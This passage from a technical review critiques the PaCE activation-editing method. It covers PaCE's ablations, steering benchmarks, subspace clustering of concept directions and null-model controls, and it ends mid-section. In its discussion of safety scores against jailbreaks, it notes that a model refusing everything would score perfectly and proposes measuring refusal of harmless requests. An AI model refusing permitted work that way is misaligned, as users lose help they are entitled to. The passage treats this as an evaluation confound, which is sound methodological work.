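The biographies also contained more claims, so the model did not become more accurate merely by writing less. Subtracting directions can't add facts about people to the model, so it either stated more of the facts it had already learned or made claims that are easier to support, such as broad statements about someone's career. The average scores don't show which of these happened.

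In the third task, a classifier rated how often the models' answers about different genders, occupations and nationalities avoided negative sentiment. PaCE improved all six averages by 6 to 15 points and scored highest on each. The smallest lead was for occupations on the 13B model, where PaCE scored 76.5% and orthogonal projection 75.1%.

### What caused the gain

PaCE differs from the vector methods in several ways at once: it has a large dictionary, a sparse code, an automatic list of concepts and many more concepts to remove. Luo and colleagues added these one step at a time on the 7B model:

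| Dictionary | Concepts removed | Safety (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few emotions | "Disgust" | 50.2 | 7.26 |
| 10,000 words | "Harmful" | 57.6 | 7.58 |
| 10,000 words | A cluster of 27, chosen by hand | 62.3 | 7.63 |
| 10,000 words | GPT-4's top 10 | 65.1 | 7.70 |
| 10,000 words | GPT-4's top 50 | 76.5 | 8.07 |

The score rises at every step, which Luo and colleagues take as support for each part of the design. But the starting point, removing "disgust" with a tiny dictionary, already scores 50.2%, while the unedited model averages 15.0% in the main comparison. If the prompts were the same, this crude edit accounts for more of the improvement than all the later steps combined. Removing disgust may help because the concept is close to harm, or these jailbreaks may be so fragile that many different edits would break them.

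The second row compares the sparse code almost directly with the two vector methods, because all three remove only "harmful". The sparse code's safety score is 57.6%, compared with 59.2% for vector addition and 58.9% for orthogonal projection, so it brings no visible gain in safety. Its fluency score is better, at 7.58 compared with 6.58 and 7.46, which fits the idea that oblique projection does less damage to everything else.

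The last step uses the same method but removes 50 concepts instead of 10. It adds 11.4 points, more than any other step in the table. PaCE also has this advantage in the main comparison, where the vector methods remove one concept each. Luo and colleagues argue that applying those methods to all 50 concepts would push the activation too far from its original value and damage the model's language. That is plausible at full strength, but they don't report testing a weaker combination of the 50 directions. The sparse code may make it safe to remove 50 concepts at once, but the experiments don't establish this.

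The last row describes the same settings as the main experiment, but its score is 76.5%, compared with 72.0% in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain this 4.5-point difference. It is larger than the 2.8 points gained by switching from a hand-picked cluster to GPT-4's list, so that gain may be noise.

Three controls would settle much of this. The first removes 50 benign atoms chosen at random from those with non-zero weights. If safety improves almost as much, the gain doesn't depend on which concepts PaCE removes.

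The second is to match the size of the edits. One would record the length of the vector that PaCE subtracts for each prompt and layer, then subtract a random vector of the same length instead. Vector addition should use the same total length too, once with "harmful" alone and once with an average of the 50 concepts. If PaCE still does better, the direction of its edit must be the reason.

The third is to repeat every condition, including the unedited model, on several samples of prompts with different random seeds. This would show how much scores vary when nothing has changed and how much the unedited model gains from a second attempt.

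Counting how often the edited model refuses harmless requests would also help, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. MMLU, perplexity and fluency might not show that the model had become too cautious in conversation.

### Near-synonyms and whole clusters

PaCE can remove a concept only if the sparse code gives it some weight. When the atom for an unwanted concept is nearly parallel to a benign atom, the code can put the weight on the benign atom instead, and the unwanted content stays in the activation.

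Suppose "brutal" is on the list of undesirable concepts and "harsh" is not, and that they have the same numbers as "college" and "university" earlier. If "harsh" has the slightly higher dot product, it gets the whole weight of 0.85, and PaCE removes nothing, although the activation is strongly aligned with "brutal". If "brutal" has the higher dot product, it gets the whole weight, and removing it reduces the activation's dot product with "brutal" from 0.90 to 0.05. A small change in the prompt could therefore determine whether PaCE edits the activation.

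A stronger ridge term doesn't help much. With τ = 0.5, "brutal" gets a weight of 0.10 in the first case, so most of the unwanted content remains.

The same thing can happen without synonyms. If we add a benign atom for "cherry" to the red apple example, pointing along (1.6, 0.8) and scaled to length 1, it can rebuild the activation with a single weight of 1.79. This gives a smaller L1 penalty than weights of 1 each on "red" and "apple". The elastic net with PaCE's settings also picks "cherry" alone. "Red" gets no weight, so PaCE leaves the activation unchanged.

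Such escapes are likely because GPT-4's list has a fixed length. A word ranked 51st counts as benign even if its atom is almost the same as that of the word ranked 50th.

This is a good reason to remove whole clusters. If "harsh" and "brutal" are both on the list, PaCE removes a weight of 0.85 whichever of them the solver chose. The third row of the ablation table uses one of the clusters that Luo and colleagues found by grouping the atoms (see the next section). It includes "murder", "violence" and "cruelty", but also "armed", "dirty", "explosive" and "notorious", which have many harmless uses. Removing it could damage an answer about military history or explosive population growth. Removing clusters also wouldn't solve the "cherry" problem unless "cherry" and "red" were in the same cluster.

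The ablation doesn't show how much clusters help, because it compares removing a cluster of 27 concepts with removing only one. A fair test would compare the cluster with 27 undesirable words from different clusters.

*HiPACE* (2026), which is not a version of PaCE despite its name, provides some related evidence from SAEs. It studies families of related SAE atoms, and its interventions indicate that the subspace a family spans affects the model's behaviour. It leaves for later work how much of the effect comes from the family's general "parent" atom and how much from the more specific ones. One would need to know this before removing a whole family.

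Another approach is to keep near-duplicates out of the dictionary. When *Beyond SAEs* applied plain sparse coding to an image model, 9,270 of the learned atoms were duplicates and only a quarter of the dictionary was usable. A penalty on similar atoms reduced the duplicates to 56. But one measure of agreement between training runs fell from 0.72 to 0.49, and the full method raised it only to 0.66. PaCE's atoms are fixed, so the equivalent there is to merge duplicates such as "supper" and "Supper". Merging "harsh" with "brutal" would be harder to justify, because they differ in meaning and someone might want to remove only one.

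### Steering with dictionaries since 2024

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. *AxBench* ranked methods for detecting concepts and also tested how well they steer. Wu and colleagues gave two Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions and tried to work a chosen concept into the answers, usually by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low score on any of them pulls it down sharply.

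| Method | Mean steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE atom chosen by its existing label | 0.165 |
| SAE atom chosen with the training texts | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

A method that detects concepts well doesn't necessarily steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but ranks last at steering here. Using the training texts to choose an SAE atom greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues also found that larger edits always made the models follow instructions less well.

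LAT, the closest relative of PaCE's extraction method, also does badly on *AxBench*. But *AxBench* tests adding a concept, which may be harder than removing one. To add baseball to a recipe, the model has to produce new and relevant text, while any disturbance may be enough to make a jailbreak fail. The benchmark also doesn't decompose the activation into many atoms, so it tests the directions but not the oblique projection.

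Prompting's lead may not carry over to PaCE's main test either. That test uses jailbreaks, which attackers write to override a model's instructions, so a prompt that forbids certain concepts is at a disadvantage.

*Steering LLMs?* argues that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because the SAEs' labels were poor. It matched atoms to the tags users gave Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches. To steer, it fixed the chosen atom's weight at a high value and added back the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't rebuild, much as PaCE does with its residual. On several forums the results came close to the published score for LoRA, though prompting did better. Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with these labels. The paper describes steering as "controlled damage" and considers it more useful for checking what an atom represents than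 for running a product.

The best results come from methods that adapt the edit to the prompt. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce a vector to add, given a description of the desired change and the model's activations on the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.091 for changes used in training, compared with 1.075 for prompting. For new changes, it scored 0.934, compared with 1.091 for prompting. A version given only the description scored 0.751 for changes used in training and 0.633 for new ones.

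PaCE also computes a different edit for each prompt, so this result is mildly encouraging for its approach. But Sun and colleagues trained their network on about 16,000 steering descriptions to produce vectors that work, while PaCE uses fixed atoms and a penalty that doesn't depend on what the model will write. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues include PaCE in their comparisons, and no independent test of it appears to have been published as of October 2026.

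## Grouping concept directions into clusters

Luo and colleagues used subspace clustering to find groups of related atoms in their dictionary. Computer-vision researchers developed this technique to sort images, for example to group photographs of faces by person. It assumes that each group of vectors lies close to its own subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin.

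Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, start from the fact that one can usually write a vector as a combination of the others in infinitely many ways. A sparse combination tends to use a few vectors from the same subspace, so its weights indicate which vectors belong together. The method has three steps:

1. Take one atom out of the dictionary, treat it as if it were an activation, and solve for its weights on the remaining atoms. Do this for every atom. This is called self-expression.
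2. Turn the weights into an affinity graph, in which each atom is a point and links join related atoms. The strength of the link between two atoms is the absolute weight of the first in the second's code plus the absolute weight of the second in the first's code.
3. Use spectral clustering to divide the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

The atom has to leave the dictionary in step 1 because its best code would otherwise be 1 times itself.

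For example, suppose that "coffee" = (1, 0), "breakfast" = (0, 1) and "tea" = (0.8, 0.6), and that all other atoms are at right angles to this plane. With a negligible penalty, the codes are:

- tea = 0.8 × coffee + 0.6 × breakfast
- coffee = 1.25 × tea − 0.75 × breakfast
- breakfast = 1.67 × tea − 1.33 × coffee

| Pair | Cosine | Link strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 0.8 | 2.05 |
| Tea and breakfast | 0.6 | 2.27 |
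| Coffee and breakfast | 0 | 2.08 |

The directions for "coffee" and "breakfast" are at right angles, but they are strongly linked because each helps to reconstruct the other when combined with "tea". The members of a subspace cluster therefore share a subspace, but some of them can be as far apart as the directions for two unrelated words.

Spectral clustering first gives each atom a number. For every link, it squares the difference between the two atoms' numbers and multiplies the result by the strength of the link. It chooses numbers that make the sum of these products small, so strongly linked atoms get similar numbers. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, giving 1 to every atom in one part and 0 to the rest makes the sum zero.

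To get 200 clusters, one finds 200 such lists of numbers, which are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link strengths and are at right angles to each other. Each atom then has 200 numbers, one from each list, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups atoms with similar numbers. The user must choose the number of clusters. K-means starts from random positions, so its result can change from run to run. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025), which groups images, runs k-means 10 times and reports the best result.

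### False links and split groups

The penalty in step 1 can cause two opposite errors. If an atom's code includes atoms from another group, the graph contains false links. If the code includes too few atoms from the atom's own group, that group may split into separate pieces.

The lasso is prone to splitting a group, because its codes generally use no more atoms than the subspace has dimensions. Suppose that 80 first names lie in a five-dimensional subspace. Each name's code then includes about five others. If no code mixes men's and women's names, no link joins the two sets, and spectral clustering has no basis for grouping them together. An L2 term spreads the weight over more atoms and makes such a split less likely, but some of the extra atoms may come from other groups.

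You et al. analyse this trade-off using the oracle region, the two opposite caps that contain the atoms with non-zero weights. Suppose we first solve for "tea" using only the atoms in its own group. Adding the rest of the dictionary then creates false links if and only if an atom from another group lies in the resulting caps. Otherwise, the code stays the same. Smaller caps therefore make false links less likely, but larger caps can include more atoms from the right group.

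The proven upper limit on the size of the caps depends on τ and on r, which measures how well the other atoms in the group cover their subspace. The value of r is the largest absolute cosine between any of these atoms and the direction in the subspace that is farthest from all of them and their negatives. For "tea", the other atoms are "coffee" and "breakfast", the farthest direction lies halfway between them, and r is 0.71.

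An atom from another group cannot get a false link if its absolute cosine with the oracle point is at most

r² / (r + (1 − τ)/τ)

This is 0.66 for "tea" when τ is 0.95, and 0.29 when τ is 0.5. For the lasso, the limit is r itself, 0.71, and the cosine must be strictly below it. The guarantee against false links therefore weakens as the L2 share grows.

The other half of the trade-off, that a lower τ makes a group connected, has less support. You et al. do not prove it, and they give a small example in which lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.88 shrinks the caps instead of enlarging them. The evidence for the L2 term comes mostly from experiments on images whose correct groups are known. The table gives the percentage of images that each method put in the right group, with the average number of non-zero weights per image in brackets.

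| Method | Coil-100 (100 objects) | PIE (68 faces) | MNIST (10 digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (TSC) | 61.3 (4) | 22.2 (8) | 85.0 (8) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 33.6 (2) | 11.3 (22) | 46.8 (10) |
| Lasso | 53.8 (7.0) | 39.1 (20.4) | 92.5 (25.4) |
| Elastic net | 69.2 (6.3) | 53.0 (82.4) | 93.8 (26.6) |

The elastic net is the most accurate method on all three datasets. Extra links are a good explanation for its 14-point gain over the lasso on the faces, where it uses four times as many weights. But they cannot explain its 15-point gain on Coil-100, where it uses slightly fewer weights than the lasso. The two methods also used different values of γ, the weight on the reconstruction error. For Coil-100, γ was 3 times the smallest workable value with the elastic net and 25 times with the lasso. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the L2 term.

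You et al. tuned every method for the highest accuracy, which requires knowing the correct groups. Nobody knows the correct groups for concept directions, so anyone clustering them has to choose τ, γ and the number of clusters another way.

### PaCE's 200 clusters

Luo and colleagues clustered the atoms for 10,000 words in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They joined each word's atoms from 19 layers into one vector with 97,280 entries, reduced it to 1,712 dimensions, and set the number of clusters to 200, an average of 50 words per cluster.

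They print ten of the clusters with a topic for each. Here are six of them:

| Topic | Words printed | Typical members | Odd members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 77 | John, Rachel, Juanita | – |
| Expense | 27 | cost, budget, rent | calories |
| Income | 19 | wage, salary, profit | waged |
| Food and drinks | 38 | coffee, supper, whisky | perfume, Cologne |
| Royalty and leadership | 20 | king, queen, empire | piston, ordinance |
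| Observation and vision | 27 | look, sight, glimpse | composed, actual |

Most of the words clearly fit their topics. Some of the distinctions are fine-grained, with separate clusters for money people spend and money they earn. "Waged" is an odd member of the income cluster, since people mostly wage wars, but it may be there because it looks like "wages". "Piston" is in the royalty cluster, though it has no obvious connection to royalty.

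The ten lists contain 317 words, about 3% of the total. The violence cluster that Luo and colleagues removed in one of their safety tests adds another 27. They call the ten clusters a sample but do not explain how they chose them. If they picked the clearest ones, the other 190 could be much less coherent.

They also do not score the clusters against a human classification such as WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. One could check how often WordNet and the clusters agree on whether two words belong together, then correct for chance agreement. Another test is to add a random word to each cluster's list and ask people to find it. The participants would have to see all 200 clusters without the topic names, because a name like "Royalty / Leadership" makes it easier to overlook a word that doesn't fit, such as "ordinance".

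The only evidence about the whole dictionary is a square grid of all the link strengths, with the words sorted by cluster. Luo and colleagues take the blocks of strong links along its diagonal as a sign of good clustering. But spectral clustering chooses groups with strong links inside them, so sorting by its output tends to produce blocks whether or not the groups mean anything.

A single number, the share of all link strength that lies inside clusters, would be easier to interpret. If directions were assigned at random to 200 equal clusters, this share would be about 0.5%. Even a much higher share would show only that the graph has groups, not whether the directions in each group are related in meaning.

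### Was it an elastic net?

Luo and colleagues call their method elastic net subspace clustering, but they report using τ = 1. That setting reduces the elastic net to the lasso, both in their own formula for coding activations and in the work of You and colleagues.

Later papers that use the method interpret τ in the same way. *Image Clustering via the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2023), which uses the solver of You and colleagues, states that larger values of τ give sparser links. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* weights the L1 norm by τ and the squared term by 1 − τ. Both papers try τ = 1, among other values.

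The clusters therefore very probably come from the lasso, without any L2 term. Only the clustering code could confirm this, and a June 2025 copy of the project's public repository does not include it. By then, Luo and colleagues had released the word list, the scenarios and a script for printing them, but not the promised full list of 200 clusters.

If the run did use the lasso, it had no grouping effect to keep related words connected. The atoms for "supper" and "Supper" are probably almost parallel, so each could take most of the weight in the other's code and leave little for "dinner" or "lunch". All of these words still ended up in the same cluster, so some links must have joined them. Other topics may have split into several clusters, but the published sample is too small to show how often this happened.

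### Lengths and signs

Luo and colleagues also incorrectly give the length of the joined vectors as 19, probably because they forgot to take the square root. Each of the 19 atoms has length 1, so the joined vector has a squared length of 19 and a length of √19, or about 4.36.

The paper divides each vector by 19 to make its length about 1, then uses the absolute dot product as the similarity. The length is actually about 0.23, so a word's similarity to itself is about 0.05 instead of 1. This mistake doesn't change a word's nearest neighbours, because dividing every vector by the same number keeps the ranking the same.

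The vectors' length could matter more for the clustering, where γ was 100. If all the vectors have length 4.36, their squared errors are 19 times as large as those of unit vectors, so a γ of 100 has the same effect as a γ of 1,900 on unit vectors. The penalty α = 1/γ effectively falls from 0.01 to about 0.0005. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the vectors before clustering.

Suppose, for example, that "supper" and "Supper" have a cosine of 0.99 and that the code for "supper" so far contains only "Supper". With α = 0.01, another atom can enter the code only if its absolute cosine with the residual is above 0.07. With α = 0.0005, the threshold falls to 0.004. Two random directions in 1,712 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.024, so most unrelated words would initially enter the code under the weaker penalty. Reporting the average number of non-zero weights, as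 You and colleagues do, would show which case applies.

The formula for choosing 1,712 dimensions contains another error, but this one has no consequences. As printed, the formula keeps the fewest dimensions that leave out less than 95% of the squared length, so it retains only a little over 5%. According to the text, 95% was retained. That must be correct, because the 501 largest of at most 10,000 components always hold more than 5% of the total, so the printed formula would never keep as many as 1,712.

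Ignoring signs is a more serious problem. Luo and colleagues compare atoms by absolute values, so "hot" and "cold" would count as near-synonyms if the model represented them by opposite directions. Subspace clustering has the same problem because its link strengths also use absolute values.

Taking the absolute value at the end also doesn't fix signs that differ from layer to layer. Suppose two words have an absolute cosine of 0.8 at every layer, but their atoms point the same way at ten layers and opposite ways at nine. Nine of the positive cosines cancel the nine negative ones, so the joined vectors have a cosine of only 0.8/19, or about 0.04. If the signs were random, the average absolute cosine would be about 0.15.

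The clusters would probably be much less coherent if the signs were that inconsistent, so the extraction code may have made them consistent. But sign differences could still have put some related words in different clusters. A safer method is to take the absolute cosine at each layer and then average over the layers. The cosines at each layer would also show whether the clusters are the same in early and late layers, which joining the layers hides.

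### The map and the neighbours of "love"

Luo and colleagues also map the 10,000 words in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm that mostly keeps neighbours in the original space close together. UMAP can distort distances and create gaps, so the map is best used to suggest groups to check in the full space.

The map does not use the 200 clusters, so it gives a second view of the same atoms. Luo and colleagues point out several regions:

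- "college", "university", "Academy" and "Institute" lie close together in a region for education.
- Countries and states form one region and cities another, with a clear boundary between them.
- Food and clothing form a region, as do positive emotions.

The map separates countries from cities. Texts about France and texts about Paris share many subjects, so a map based only on subject matter might well mix them. The separation suggests that the atoms also reflect what kind of thing a word names. But it could also come from the scenarios, since GPT-4 may write about visiting a city and about the government of a country.

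For individual words, the paper ranks the other concepts by absolute similarity and shows the top ten. "Affection" and "friendship" are among the nearest to "love". This ranking tests closeness better than the subspace clusters do, because it compares the directions themselves. But a few well-chosen words can't show how often the method works, and ordinary word vectors would probably give similar neighbours for "love". A more useful test would take a large random sample of words and count how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours a thesaurus lists as related.

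### Neighbourhoods among learned features

SAE atoms, usually called features, avoid some of these problems. They don't come from a word list or a template containing the word. Their signs also have a definite meaning, because a standard SAE never gives a feature a negative weight. If related features still lie close together, the PaCE template can't be the reason.

Researchers at Anthropic reported such neighbourhoods in 2023 and 2024. Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to map the features from SAEs of several sizes, and features that responded to similar texts formed clusters.

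In 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended this to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They ranked a feature's neighbours by cosine similarity. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz, were close to the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries were farther still. Features seem to become gradually less related as the distance between them grows, at least around the features they examined.

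The size of the SAE affects what a neighbourhood contains. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The model was the same each time, so the extra neighbours came from dividing the same region of activation space more finely. The number of close neighbours a feature has therefore depends partly on how many features the SAE has available for that region.

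Bhalla and colleagues found a related effect for concepts that vary continuously, which a model may represent as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. SAEs covered these shapes with many local features that partly duplicated one another, so a tight group of features may be pieces of one concept rather than several related concepts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend studying groups of features as units and developing methods that look for the whole shape.

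### *The Geometry of Concepts*

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied the arrangement of SAE features more broadly. They looked for structure at three scales, which they call atoms, brains and galaxies.

The smallest structures are "crystals", groups of four points at the corners of a parallelogram or trapezoid. "Man", "woman", "king" and "queen" from the word-vector example form a parallelogram if the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". If the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid.

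Unlike clusters, crystals depend on the differences between points, so a crystal's four points can be far apart. One can search for crystals by subtracting every pair of vectors and clustering the differences, since all pairs that differ in gender, for example, should have roughly the same difference.

Exact parallelograms are also a strict requirement for SAE features, which usually have length 1. A parallelogram whose four corners are equally far from the origin must be a rectangle, so the step for gender would have to be at right angles to the step for royalty. Trapezoids are less constrained, but they are also easier to find by accident.

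A direct search for crystals among SAE features gave mostly noise. Li and colleagues found clearer crystals in Gemma-2-2B's activations for single words after removing directions that had little to do with the relation in question, such as word length. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate known groups while keeping the members of each group close together. Because this method uses the known relations to choose which directions to keep, the evidence is weaker than evidence from a blind search. Testing the chosen directions on new pairs of words would address this.

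At the middle scale are "lobes", large regions of features that tend to fire in the same texts. A feature fires when its weight is above zero. Li and colleagues grouped features by how often they fired in the same blocks of 256 tokens, without using their directions. They then checked whether the features in each group also lay close together in activation space. Features for mathematics and code formed one lobe.

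Counting only joint firings would favour features that fire very often. The phi coefficient, one of the measures tried, corrects for this. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, which record whether each feature fired in each block. Suppose two features each fire in 100 out of 10,000 blocks, and fire together in 50. They would be expected to share one block by chance, and phi is 0.49. If two features each fire in 9,000 blocks and share 8,100, phi is 0, because 8,100 is the number expected by chance.

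Li and colleagues report that groups of features that fire together are much closer in space than they would be if the geometry were random, but only when the groups are fairly large. This is therefore good evidence that broad subjects occupy different regions, but it doesn't show that a particular feature's nearest neighbours fire with it.

At the largest scale, the cloud of features varies more in some directions than in others. The variances along its principal components follow a power law, with the variance of the k-th component roughly proportional to 1/kˢ for some number s. With s = 1, the tenth component would have a tenth of the variance of the first. If the features were spread evenly in all directions, the variances would be about the same. The decline is steepest in the middle layers, so a few directions account for more of the variance there than in other layers.

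The third result complicates the second because features in a cloud with a few dominant directions overlap more than they would in an even cloud, even if they form no clusters. Comparing them with evenly spread random directions can therefore exaggerate how much of their closeness is related to subject matter.

### Close directions and joint firing

The cosine between two features' directions compares what the features add to an activation, while the phi coefficient compares when they are active. Two features can be similar by one measure and not by the other.

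Features for Monday and Tuesday may have similar directions, since both name a day. They rarely fire on the same token, because a single word seldom means both, but they may well fire in the same block of 256 tokens, such as a weekly timetable. Features for French text and for cookery can fire together on every token of a French recipe and still have directions at right angles, because each adds something different. Co-occurrence within blocks of 256 tokens therefore mostly shows which subjects occur in the same texts, while co-occurrence on single tokens shows which features the SAE uses in combination.

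Sparsity widens the gap between the two measures. In the earlier example, with PaCE's settings, only one of the nearly parallel atoms for "college" and "university" received any weight. If this pattern held across a large collection of texts, the two atoms would almost never receive weight on the same token. Someone who grouped concepts by their sparse codes might then conclude that "college" and "university" are unrelated, even though comparing their directions would suggest they are near-synonyms.

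## Testing clusters against chance and simpler explanations

Words such as "coffee", "supper" and "whisky" could form a cluster even if the language model did not organise its concepts by meaning. Some atoms might be close by chance, the texts behind them might share vocabulary, or the method might divide any data into neat groups. Researchers can check such explanations with a null model, which is data that lack the structure in question but otherwise resemble the real data. If the same analysis finds equally good clusters in both, the simpler explanation is enough to account for them.

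### Chance

In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and typically has a size of about 1/√n. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) compares 3 dimensions, where all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely, with 500, where nearly all are close to zero. A nearest neighbour is the best match among thousands of candidates, so it is closer than a typical pair. For 10,000 random directions, the values are:

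| Dimensions | Typical absolute cosine | Absolute cosine with nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

A neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 would be far closer than chance predicts if PaCE's atoms were spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions of the larger model, but unremarkable if they effectively occupied only 100.

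We can estimate the effective number of dimensions by squaring the sum of the variances along the principal components and dividing by the sum of the squared variances. A hundred components with equal variance count as 100 dimensions. Under the power law from the previous section with s = 1, 5,120 components count as only about 51. Two random vectors with those variances typically have a cosine of about 0.14, ten times the typical value when variance is spread evenly across all 5,120 components.

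Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy. A shared mean has a similar effect. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Any two vectors then have a cosine of 0.5, even if their concepts are unrelated. Departures from right angles can therefore come from something all the vectors share, whereas *Epistemology of Generative AI* treats learned departures as carrying meaning.

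Centring subtracts the average vector to remove a shared mean, but it can fail if the signs of the atoms are arbitrary, as they are in PaCE. If half the atoms in the example point the opposite way, their common parts cancel in the average, so centring leaves the absolute cosines at about 0.5. Making the signs consistent first, or removing the shared axis directly, avoids this problem.

Whitening centres the data and also rescales the principal components so that they all have the same variance. This removes the overall anisotropy, but it magnifies directions with little variance, which may be mostly noise.

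A good null model is a set of 10,000 random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real atoms, scaled to length 1 and sorted into 200 clusters in the same way. If the real atoms have a larger share of their link strength inside clusters than the random vectors do, they are grouped more than their mean and covariance would produce. This test is strict because the random vectors share the real atoms' anisotropy, some of which may come from broad subjects such as food and politics.

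Shuffling the words among the atoms leaves every cluster in place but breaks the connection between words and directions. It therefore tests whether the words in a cluster are more closely related than randomly assigned words would be, but not whether clusters exist.

### The input text

To test whether shared vocabulary explains the clusters, one can cluster the concepts using only word counts from their scenarios, giving less weight to words that are common across concepts. PaCE's scenarios are public, so anyone could run this test, ideally both with and without counting the concept word itself.

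Mutual information compares the two sets of clusters by measuring how much knowing a concept's cluster in one set narrows down its cluster in the other. It is positive even for unrelated clusterings, because some words end up together in both by chance. For two random divisions of 10,000 words into 200 equal clusters, it is about 29% of its maximum. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the result, so that random clusterings average 0 and identical ones score 1.

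AMI should also be compared with a realistic upper limit. One can estimate this limit by splitting each concept's scenarios in half, extracting a set of atoms from each half, clustering each set, and computing the AMI between the two clusterings. Suppose it is 0.60. Word overlap could then account for most of the repeatable structure if the word-count clusters and the atom clusters had an AMI of 0.55, but not if their AMI were only 0.10.

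High agreement would still be ambiguous, since texts about related concepts tend to share words. The most informative cases are those where grouping concepts by meaning and grouping them by vocabulary would give different clusters. For example, if several scenarios for "bias" are about accents, like the one described earlier, the atom for "bias" should be close to "accent" if the clusters reflect shared words, but closer to "prejudice" if they reflect meaning. Plain word counts performed well in *AxBench*, which is a reason to take the explanation based on shared words seriously.

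### Word statistics

Even if the clusters don't come from PaCE's scenarios, they could come from word patterns in the model's training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse how learning to predict the next word can produce semantic groups.

A table with a row for each word and a column for each context can record which words follow which contexts. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average centres the table. For example, if "dog" and "shark" follow "The organism that can swim is", and "apple" and "tulip" follow "The organism that uses sunlight for food is", the centred rows are (½, −½) for "dog" and "shark" and (−½, ½) for "apple" and "tulip".

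Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training leads a model to factor this table by singular value decomposition, which breaks it into separate patterns ordered by size. The example has only one pattern, which gives "dog" and "shark" the same vector and the two plants the opposite one. "Dog" and "shark" become similar because they follow the same context, even though they never occur in the same sentence and the training text contains no statement that a dog is an animal.

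In a larger example of this kind, the largest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A word's signs on the first few patterns place it in nested groups, such as animals, mammals and felines. The analysis suggests that a model learns the larger patterns first, so broad categories should appear before narrow ones.

The underlying theory assumes that each context's vector can take any value and that the model has at least as many dimensions as words. Real models have far fewer. Gemma-2B, for instance, has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens. The theory therefore offers a plausible mechanism but does not prove that large models follow it exactly.

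The word-vector arithmetic from the first section has a similar explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts from how often two words occur near each other, divided by how often they would if they were independent. If the logarithm of this ratio is a sum of separate contributions from a word's attributes, such as gender and royalty, then subtracting "man" from "king" leaves only the contribution of royalty. Subtracting "woman" from "queen" leaves the same contribution, so the four words form a parallelogram.

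Removing every pair in the relation, such as "king" with "queen", from the text does not destroy the pattern. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same for the months of the year. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the researchers prove that this symmetry arranges the months' word vectors in a circle. The circle persists at moderate embedding dimensions even after they delete every sentence that mentions two months.

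They attribute this to the season, which affects many words besides the months. "December" and "January" can both occur near "snow", so their vectors stay close even if the two words never occur together. A researcher therefore can't rule out a statistical explanation by removing only the sentences that mention both concepts.

One could test how much of PaCE's structure simple word statistics reproduce by clustering ordinary word vectors for the same 10,000 words and computing the AMI between those clusters and PaCE's. If this AMI is about as high as the AMI between clusters built from two halves of PaCE's scenarios, PaCE's clusters are little evidence that the language model has learned more than these statistics.

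That would explain where the structure came from, since a model trained to predict text has to learn the statistics of text. The structure would still be real, because the directions are close whatever the cause. But a cluster would then be weaker evidence of a special mechanism for organising concepts. Whether later layers use the closeness is a separate question.

### An untrained network

Some structure may come from the network's architecture and its input, without any learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on the activations of ordinary Pythia models and of Pythia models with random parameters, using several model sizes and ways of randomising. In many settings, SAEs from the ordinary and random models scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well automatically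 written descriptions fitted their features.

An SAE can find easily described features in a random network because the network still receives real text. If the network gives each token its own random vector, for example, the SAE can learn a feature that fires on "dog". Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the features are. A feature for one word and a feature for animals in general might get equally good descriptions, but only the second suggests that the model has learned a category.

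The result concerns average scores for features, so it doesn't show that random networks produce semantic clusters. To test whether they do in PaCE's case, one would run the same scenarios through an untrained copy of Llama 2, extract the atoms and cluster them. An untrained network mixes the vectors of the words in a prompt but has learned nothing about their meanings, so any food cluster would have to come from shared words or the architecture.

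A control network with randomised layers but trained token vectors would still contain learned word meanings. The cleanest comparison is to randomise the whole network, then restore the trained token vectors in a second run to see how much they contribute.

### The map

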